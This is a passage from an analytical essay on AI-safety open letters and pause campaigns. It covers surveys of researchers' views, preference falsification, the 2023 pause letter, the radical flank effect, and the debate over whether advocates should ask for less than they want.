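Krueger called extinction a taboo topic, and Hendrycks's talk of a "coming-out" implied the same. Both men helped to organise the statement, so it suits them to remember a silent majority, but surveys that promise anonymity can be used to check their account. AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences about the long-run effects of advanced AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the summer of 2022, almost a year before the statement, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and 48% gave at least 10%. Some 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Most respondents already agreed with something close to the statement, even though signing it supposedly took courage.

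The group repeated the survey in October 2023, five months after the statement, with 2,778 respondents. Public talk about extinction had changed enormously by then, but the median private estimate was still 5%, as Kuran's theory predicts.

Only about one in six of the researchers invited to the 2022 survey replied, and worried people may have been keener to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Such a bias would make the level of concern doubtful, but it would affect the comparison between years less, since the questions were very similar. A more serious problem is that these figures describe only researchers' own opinions. Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think, so to demonstrate it, a survey must also ask researchers what share of their colleagues they think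 would agree.

More of the respondents worried about some other dangers than about extinction. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* notes that 86% felt substantial or extreme concern about disinformation made with AI. A statement on disinformation could have attracted more names than one on extinction, but professors already felt free to complain about deepfakes, and creating common knowledge is useful only where people say less than they believe.

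The survey also shows a nervous researcher what proportion of her colleagues agree with her, which is many of them, but not who they are. The statement names people she could publicly join, though nobody can tell from its 350 signatures how many others saw the text and declined.

Press reports can garble a proportion, too. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported in its headline that one scientist in five thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities. According to the article's own summary, the respondents put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 20%. A researcher who wants to know whether she is alone in worrying would conclude from the headline that worried scientists are a minority, but from the summary that a one-in-five chance of catastrophe is a normal estimate.

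### Signing only if others do

When the Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement in October 2025, its president, Max Tegmark, made company employees an offer that closely resembles the private collection of names in the example. Anyone worried about a backlash could email him a promise to sign if enough others from the same company also signed, and could choose how many were enough, perhaps 5 or 10. If everyone at a company chose 10, he could publish their names once eleven people had promised, but none before then. The offer took little effort to make, but employees had to trust him with a secret that could harm their careers.

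*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would apply the method to actions rather than statements. Employees would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for K months if at least N people at each leading company made the same pledge. They could go on leave, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify their jobs and keep their names secret until enough had pledged. Meanwhile, it would publish a running total for each company, disguised as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on.

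The running total would show researchers how many colleagues shared their worry without exposing anyone. It might also correct a false impression among outsiders, who may infer that AI can't be very dangerous if the people who know it best keep building it. Some of those people may keep building it because they feel powerless to stop alone.

The proposal concedes that there may be no risk-free way to check a work email address. It also lists reasons for refusing that secrecy cannot remove once the pledge takes effect. A researcher could be fired, and one on an H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at Chinese companies might face worse. These risks would push thresholds far above those for signing a one-sentence statement. According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that governments cannot leave restraint to the industry.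 But if a public counter stayed at "Org. A: 3", worried employees at that company would take it to mean that they were nearly alone, even if they were not. Organisers would do better to hide the totals until they are reasonably large.

### What a second or third statement can still reveal

Once everyone knows that leading scientists rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, a second such statement from the same people adds very little. Later statements can still create new common knowledge if they have different signatories or make a different claim.

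*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of AI companies, did both. No leader from Meta signed the 2023 statement, but Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, signed this one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already shown that he took the danger seriously by signing in 2023. By signing again, he showed that he also wanted governments to have a way of slowing the field. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the text "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The organisers published the first names all at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), so no employee had to be the second to sign in public.

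Six weeks later, insiders began to speak out without anyone organising them. On Sunday 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seemed "absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes. Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". By Thursday, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts. The following week, TechRadar's *Why are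 US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* observed that several chief executives had "suddenly" begun to call for a slowdown.

It looks like Granovetter's chain, and Coxon was well placed to start it because he had already given up the job he might have lost by speaking. He also gave an almost textbook description of preference falsification. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

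His complaint counts against the view that the 2023 statement ended the silence. Three years after the heads of the main companies signed a statement that used the word "extinction", one of their own researchers still heard one thing in the office and read another in the newspapers. The most likely explanation is that common knowledge covers only the claim that people endorsed. The 2023 signers made it known that the risk deserved priority, but not that some of them expected disaster within a few years, because the 22-word text included no date or probability.

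The chain is one possible reading of that week, but people may instead have spoken up at about the same time because they had read the same alarming evidence, without waiting for one another. Pachocki wrote before Coxon did, and he had already signed the July statement. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The "now" suggests that Christiano had changed his mind, whereas a person in Kuran's theory only stops hiding what they already believed.

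Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) stood out because its signers blamed a single company by name. "Recursive self-improvement" means AI that builds better versions of itself. By November, readers had known for years that prominent people feared where AI was heading, but they learned from this statement who was prepared to accuse Anthropic in public.

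### Was the silence fear or disagreement?

People may not sign a statement because they are afraid, disagree with it or have never thought about the issue. Fear and mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views explain a good deal in the case of the 2023 statement, because a clear majority of the researchers surveyed a year earlier already wanted safety to be given higher priority.

Calls to slow down are different because AI researchers are divided over them. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, 29% favoured it and the rest took neither side. Even if an organiser could have guaranteed that nobody would face reprisals, most of them would still have been hard to persuade to sign a call for a pause. The survey team thought that a few loud voices were drowning out the range of opinion, so researchers may well have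 misjudged one another's views, but there was no hidden consensus.

Opinion seems to have moved since then. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the gap between 40% and more than half does not measure change. Still, wanting to slow or stop development is a stronger position than not wanting maximum speed, and it drew more support. If the figure is representative, a worried researcher who thinks in late 2026 that she belongs to a small minority is wrong, though in 2025 she would have been right to think that only a small minority supported a pause.

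Tegmark offered his October 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. They had little reason to fear their employers, so disagreement or commercial interest better explains their silence. But an employee at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. Someone who had signed in 2023 would happily have endorsed the first half of the new text, but objected to making the decision depend on public support.

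An OpenAI employee who disagreed with the statement still encouraged any colleague who wanted to sign it to do so, and did not believe they would suffer for it. As far as this employee knew, nobody had faced pushback for signing an earlier petition in favour of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. If that is right, some people at these companies kept quiet for fear of a punishment that nobody intended. Seeing colleagues sign and keep their jobs would probably reassure them more than a milder text would.

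## What did the 2023 pause letter gain and lose by naming a demand?

Two months before the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute had also tried to open up discussion of AI risk. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, it asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The organisers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If that failed, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

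The organisers also used the words of OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. They replied, "We agree. That point is now." This made it hard for OpenAI to call the idea absurd, although it could still call it premature.

### How precise was the demand?

The letter's demand was clear about how long the pause should last, six months, and about what it covered: companies would stop training certain models but could still sell the ones they already had. The threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was harder to apply because a company can't be sure how powerful a model is until it has trained it. To know which training runs to stop, it needs something it can measure in advance.

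The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, suggested that the pause could apply to training runs whose total computation exceeded "some threshold", but did not name one. GPT-4's total would have been the obvious choice, but OpenAI had kept it secret. The institute's policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), dated 12 April, had to rely on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as the next largest model and about 70 times as much as GPT-3.

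With a gap that wide, the vagueness probably made little difference in March 2023. Nearly every laboratory was far below the limit, and the few companies that could exceed it knew it applied to them. But the vagueness would have mattered as soon as anyone tried to enforce the pause. In the FAQs, the organisers also described the forbidden models as "larger than GPT-4", which an engineer could take to mean having more parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Scott Alexander (2023) reported in *Pause For Thought* that Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause, predicted that companies would exploit such definitions by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

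Companies could also have kept improving GPT-4 during a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, pointed out that they would still be free to collect data, refine their models and add plug-ins, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4 less than two weeks after releasing it. Mowshowitz was not very worried about the next model, and he worried more about plug-ins and similar additions than about the training run the organisers wanted to stop.

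The organisers were least clear about when the pause would end. They asked for at least six months, but also wrote that nobody should develop powerful systems until there was good reason to expect benefits and "manageable" risks. In one passage of the policy paper, they restated the demand as a pause until laboratories had protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Mowshowitz's biggest worry about the letter was that this burden of proof came close to a ban. Signatories could correctly read the text as asking for either a six-month break or a stop with no end date.

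### Detail after the signatures

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories first heard of it when someone asked them to sign. Most of the policy detail came three weeks later in *Policymaking in the Pause*, which the institute addressed to governments "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

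The 14-page paper makes seven recommendations. It calls on governments to require independent auditors to certify powerful general-purpose systems before release, to grant access to large amounts of computing power only after a risk assessment, and to require chips that can alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. It recommends making developers of general-purpose AI strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. It also recommends that each country set up an AI agency, following a plan by Anton Korinek, who later helped organise the economists' statement. If governments build national AI laboratories, the paper recommends that at least a quarter of the resources go to technical safety projects.

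The seven recommendations are close to a detailed programme, although the organisers still did not say how much computing power counts as large. They also differ from the letter people had signed. Its signers asked for institutions to help society cope with economic and political disruption, which none of the recommendations covers. A separate recommendation deals with leaked models, which the letter had mentioned in only a few words.

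Nobody had to sign the policy paper, so the organisers lost no supporters over its recommendations on strict liability or chip monitoring. But they pointed out in the introduction that more than 20,000 people had joined their call for a pause, and a hurried official could have assumed that they all backed the recommendations too. Noah Smith refused to sign the economists' statement in 2026 because he feared something similar.

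The organisers admitted in both the FAQs and the policy paper that governments might need more than six months to do what they asked. They argued that a pause would still help "channel the political will" and would "hold the moving target still" while lawmakers caught up.

### Did the organisers expect anyone to pause?

No company had paused by September. Max Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said many people were anxious about AI but feared being branded "Luddite scaremongers" if they said so, and his key goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn similarly said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had wanted to make experts' growing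 fears known and see how people responded.

Tegmark said only afterwards that he had never expected the letter to win a pause, but some evidence from the time supports him. The organisers wrote their policy paper knowing that companies might ignore them. In its newsletter of 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute recalled the physicists who had petitioned the US government in 1945 not to use the atomic bomb against Japan, and asked readers to consider how likely AI laboratories were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure. In the FAQs of the same day, though, the organisers called a pause by the companies their "central hope", so they may have hoped for one without expecting it.

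Tegmark's goal sounds much like that of the Center for AI Safety, and a sentence with no demand would have put fewer people off. But a statement that the risk deserves priority could not have shown a worried researcher that other people wanted to slow down.

If nobody expects a demand to succeed, its supporters have little reason to check whether it would work. Alexander reported a widespread belief that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If that was right, a company could have announced a six-month pause without changing its plans.

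Asking for a six-month pause also set a date by which the letter could be judged to have failed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) appeared just as the six months ran out. By then Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, was talking about "slowing down" AI rather than a six-month pause. A priority statement can't be reported as a failure in this way because it has no deadline to miss. But the deadline also helped the organisers by giving journalists a reason to return to the subject. The institute's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* lists anniversary coverage in about ten outlets, from Wired to Le Figaro.

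Organisers can also use a refusal as evidence for their next demand. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) argued that developers had revealed "beyond all doubt" that they put speed and competitive advantage first, so lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. The refusal is weaker evidence than he suggests. In Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, said he thought a pause was unlikely, partly because no company trusted the others to stop. A company in that position might carry on even if its leaders wanted to pause, and the organisers had written in the FAQs that they believed the leaders wanted to. Kuipers's explanation still supports Aguirre's conclusion, because a law would bind all the companies at once.

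### Signers who disagreed with what they signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed signers in spring 2023 for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signer from MIT, and offered a 30-minute interview or a written form. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed, and the students spoke to 21 signers personally.

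Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right step. Few agreed with most of the text. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect an apocalypse and talked instead about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

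These signatories wanted someone's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he believed they would make a difference and a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Baeza-Yates concluded from the most famous names on the list that the letter could have an impact on the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up".

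The signers differed even more in the policies they favored than in their reasons. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing", although he had signed a letter asking them to do just that. James Koppel, a software engineer, thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of human extinction was reason enough not to try. Every signer in the study agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that the market could not be left to govern it alone, a position short enough to state in one sentence.

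In the invented example of experts who each accept 90% of clauses, nobody signs a text that contains a clause they reject. But Vardi rejected nearly all of the pause letter's clauses and signed it anyway. A specific demand may therefore lose organisers fewer signatures than the example implies, but each signature is weaker evidence of what the signer wants. It was also easier for Vardi to overlook his objections because, unlike Sam Altman, he would not have had to stop anything himself.

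The study covers a small group, and Struckman and Kupiec are open about its biases. Signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, when it was already clear that nobody was pausing, so signers could easily say they had never expected a pause. The institute had also personally invited many of the early signers. The thousands who signed after finding the letter online may have been more enthusiastic about a pause.

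### A compromise between rival pauses

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a six-month pause. He called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". He thought people had signed it to express support for one of the positions it compromised between. The participants who favoured some kind of pause wanted very different kinds.

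| Version | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | At once | After six months, or somewhat longer |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Before less careful rivals catch up |
| Regulatory pause | At once | When a regulator can check new models |
| Total stop | At once | No planned end, though it might hold for only a few decades |

The objections to the simple version are fairly technical. Chips would keep improving during the six months, so companies might make one large jump afterwards instead of several small ones, which would give researchers fewer chances to find and fix problems. The most careful companies would be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the rest. Safety researchers would gain some time, but they learn most from advanced models, so the same six months would be more useful to them later. People who accept these arguments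 need to know when a pause would start and what would end it, and the letter's organisers had not settled either question to their satisfaction.

Alexander's "nobody" is too strong. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause would be "a particularly wise decision", and an anonymous signer thought a six-month break would have improved the adoption of a technology at almost any moment in history. Alexander's verdict better fits specialists who had spent months thinking about the details than the neuroethicists and roboticists who also signed. Not all the specialists signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought six months was far too short, while Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed because he saw the letter as a step in the right direction.

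The demand for a six-month pause made the signers look more united than they were, because a specific number looks like something people have worked out and agreed on. The 22-word statement clearly leaves the remedy open.

### Did the letter hurt the cause?

Mowshowitz did not sign in 2023, but he was glad the letter existed. He valued it almost entirely as a symbol and as practice, because companies that had once paused together might find it easier to do so again when it mattered. When some critics complained that the organisers had not specified the later steps, he answered that people who sign only when they know and like every future detail will never coordinate.

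By October 2025, Mowshowitz had decided that he was wrong to welcome the pause letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he wrote that the letter had weakened the "superior" one-sentence statement, and that opponents had used it for years as a "club" against anyone who warned about future AI. They claimed that all such people must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he said was usually false. If he is right, a demand can harm people who never signed it, because they have to spend time denying that they support it before they can say what they do support.

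People who think bold demands widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can safely support, would expect the letter to have helped the later statement. Mowshowitz draws on years of arguing about AI but gives no examples, and opponents also had a harsher text to quote. Soon after the letter came out, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that Belrose used in her case against pausing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still signed the statement two months after the letter, so any damage must have come afterwards, when people who heard a warning about extinction took it for another call to pause.

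Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed, by implying that nobody else cared about humanity. Inflection was building large models itself, so Hoffman was not a neutral judge.

### What the demand achieved

Struckman and Kupiec praised the organisers for making a "concrete proposal", which they thought had brought together some of AI's strongest minds and started hundreds of conversations. Within two months, they wrote, people had made just about every argument for and against the letter. A company leader can agree with a priority statement and do nothing more, but someone who reads a call to stop has to accept it, reject it or object to its terms. Altman objected to the letter's terms when he complained that it lacked technical nuance. The economist Tyler Cowen gathered opponents'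 objections, and in doing so he had to defend continuing without a pause.

The letter's effects on policy are harder to trace. Gary Marcus, a signer, observed after six months that "no new laws have passed". After a year, Aguirre could list an executive order by President Biden, a declaration signed by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. But the EU had drafted that law before the letter appeared, and GPT-4 would have alarmed some politicians even without the letter. The Future of Life Institute was also encouraged when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, mentioned extinction in a speech in September 2023, but that word appears in the May statement, not in the pause letter. A more direct example is UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which the institute says cited the letter when it urged member states to move faster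 on AI ethics. UNESCO was asking for its own general principles, though, not for a pause.

The May statement made headlines around the world without a demand, so organisers don't need one to get coverage. The pause letter's demand had more effect on what people argued about. In March they argued over whether to slow AI down, a question pollsters could put to people who knew nothing about how models work. Tegmark told Albergotti about a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. That figure is more useful to a politician than a poll showing that voters consider AI a priority, because she can see which policy they would support.

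## Do far-reaching demands make moderate ones easier or harder to win?

Zvi Mowshowitz came to believe that the pause letter had weakened the milder statement that followed it. Many campaigners would expect the opposite, because they think someone has to ask for a lot to make a smaller request sound reasonable. They often call this "shifting the Overton window", though Joseph Overton, who devised the concept, meant something else by it.

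### What Overton meant by the window

Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that campaigns for limited government. In the mid-1990s, according to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation with no votes in a legislature could still influence its laws. He lined up the possible policies on a subject from the least government involvement to the most. For schools, one end is no public role in education, and the other is a rule that every child must attend a federally controlled school. Virtually no politician supports either. The policies politicians can support without losing votes lie in between, and Overton's colleagues named this range after him when he died in 2003.

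The range of politically acceptable policies, called the Overton window, can move. Americans once banned alcohol by federal law, which hardly any politician would propose now. They also used to be lenient about drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after her daughter was killed, and the campaign took decades to get tough penalties into law in all 50 states. Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders". They occasionally move the window by endorsing something outside it, but usually the public's values change first.

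Overton's model doesn't imply that an extreme proposal pulls the window towards itself. Lehman insisted that the concept only describes how ideas come in and out of fashion, and doesn't recommend extreme proposals. The Mackinac Center suggests that people whose idea lies outside the window use research on costs and consequences, messages that appeal to the public, and influential coalitions. An open letter can be both a message and a coalition, but in Overton's model it succeeds by convincing voters that its own demand is right, which may take as long as Lightner's campaign did. In the popular version of the model, a demand that hardly anyone accepts is supposed to bring quicker results by helping a different, milder one. Sociologists have studied that possibility since the 1980s as the "radical flank effect".

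### Radical flanks and civil rights donations

The sociologist Herbert Haines used the term "radical flank effects" for the help or harm that a movement's radicals do to its moderates. His book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988) challenged the popular belief that black radicals had damaged the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash.

Haines collected figures on what seven organisations received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970, and ranked the organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onwards, which suggests that radicals did not frighten donors away from the whole movement. The two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had turned to moderate organisations, which they had once considered radical,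 because the alternatives now alarmed them more. He made a similar argument about legislation, noting that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that both laws met old demands of the moderates.

The evidence has large gaps. The political scientist Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, pointed out that 46% of Haines's income figures were estimated or missing. Haines also left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of the income comparison, even though his argument relied on the alarm they caused.

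Haines's later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, explained that outsiders judge how radical a group is by its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. By that definition, a letter can be radical in its demands or phrasing, even though signing a letter is among the mildest tactics. Haines's historical cases can't show whether radical demands would have been enough without radical tactics, because radical groups usually have both.

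### Separating radical aims from radical tactics

It is also hard to tell cause from effect in historical records, since radicals may adopt drastic tactics because moderates are already winning attention. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* by running two online experiments that varied aims and tactics separately.

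In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animals for food. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it. The second experiment, with 1,656 people, had the same design but used climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. In the radical version of the tactics, its members damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

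When one group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate one. Both increases were small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

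The finding about aims matters more for open letters, because they make far-reaching demands peacefully. The aims had little effect on average support for the moderate group.

| What the other group was like | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate aims | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate tactics, radical aims | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate aims | 5.32 | 73.5 |
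| Radical tactics, radical aims | 5.17 | 72.8 |

A letter calling for a ban is most like the group with moderate tactics and radical aims. The moderate group did slightly better when paired with that group than with another moderate one, by 0.22 points out of 7 and 1.8 out of 100. With a few hundred people in each version, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore give organisers no good reason to expect a far-reaching letter to help a milder one, although they don't rule out a small benefit.

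The effect on the radical group's own support was much larger. Participants gave the group that wanted to end the use of animals for food an average support rating of 2.53 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the group that wanted better farms. Radical aims also reduced support for the climate group. People who make a far-reaching demand may lose a lot of goodwill while barely helping their moderate allies.

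Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because outsiders trust actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good. The public may be just as sceptical of open letters. The researchers also acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast easy to see. With more time in between, people who dislike the radicals might come to dislike the moderates too, and opponents might tell them that the two groups are the same.

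### What happened after real protests

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, studied a week in November 2022 when the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the protests and reached 1,415 of the same people again within ten days after they ended. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab, the research group behind the survey.

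There was no comparison group of people who missed the protests, and the UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time. Social Change Lab accepts that the conference may explain the overall rise. It argues that the protests had a separate effect, because greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. If so, the protests increased support for a moderate organisation but not for the policies it wants, which is a poor result for campaigners trying to pass a bill. There were also signs of polarisation. Among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, those who were more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to be less favourable to climate policies, though the evidence that this changed during the protests was weak.

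Other researchers have found less benefit or none. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment in which 8,001 French people read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for measures such as a carbon tax, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. In Denmark, Clara Vandeweerdt found that people who saw activists block a road to protest against new motorways became more likely to support the motorways (University of Copenhagen, 2025). Yet after seeing coverage of disruptive protests, people generally ranked climate change as a more important issue. Activists can apparently draw attention to a problem while losing support for their solution.

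The effect may also depend on who is reading. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared coverage of Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised demonstrations, with coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads. After a month with more reports about Last Generation, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Comments at left-leaning outlets were also more favourable, but neither benefit lasted, and comments at right-leaning outlets were more hostile.

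A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals sometimes help moderates and sometimes harm them, and concluded that harm is more likely when radicals use violence. None of the experiments described here is about AI, and nearly all of them test what activists do rather than what they ask for. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* is a partial exception because it counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. Its three experiments found that such tactics reduced support for the cause, even though they attract publicity. An inflammatory tone might therefore reduce support for a letter's cause even if the demand alone would not.

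### Yudkowsky's article in Time

AI risk advocacy gained a radical flank in print on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in Time that he respected the signers and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was "asking for too little". He wanted to "shut it all down", and thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

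Yudkowsky explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he had put such an unpopular idea in writing because people who first hear about the danger, and sensibly conclude that "maybe we should not", deserve an honest account of what stopping would take. He also argued that policymakers would agree to so large a demand only if they realised that carrying on as usual would kill their own children. If he is right, a milder demand could make a halt harder to win by suggesting that the danger is milder too.

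In the experiments' terms, Yudkowsky had radical aims but a moderate tactic, since he only wrote an article. Governments would carry out the airstrikes he mentioned, to enforce an international agreement. But a reader who knows only the line about airstrikes could easily think he wants activists to use violence, and the research suggests most clearly that radicals harm moderates when they are violent. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement must have seemed moderate compared with the article when company heads signed it two months later, but it required nothing of them, so it is hard to credit Yudkowsky for their signatures.

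### Is it dishonest to ask for less?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who both wanted to halt the development of AI with general, human-level abilities, made a moral argument against asking for less. In a forum post in late 2023, they described reasoning they kept hearing from people worried about AI. These people thought that stopping would be best but was infeasible, and that nobody would listen to them about feasible measures if they called for a stop, so they pushed for the feasible measures and kept quiet about the rest. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They replied "YOU ARE the Overton window" to anyone who felt trapped by it.

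Leahy and Alfour also had a practical complaint. AI companies had begun to adopt "responsible scaling policies", promises to take more precautions as models become more capable. According to Leahy and Alfour, many safety researchers praised these policies loudly but kept quiet about their belief that a saner world would stop altogether. When the two then asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. This is Kuran's preference falsification, but by advocates who thought they were being strategic.

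The most popular comment argued that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and that she deceives nobody unless she hides her preference for $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at the AI companies and their funders wanted a halt. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour had mistaken disagreement for secrecy. Leahy and Alfour had complained in particular about Paul Christiano's silence, but a reader pointed out that he had spoken up on the same forum that day. An animal rights advocate doubted that any social movement had got far without compromise.

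The minimum wage example rebuts the charge of lying, but only for people who state their larger preference somewhere. Another commenter described a case where this was doubtful. In May 2023 a US senator quoted Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, said Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, though two weeks later he signed a statement that did.

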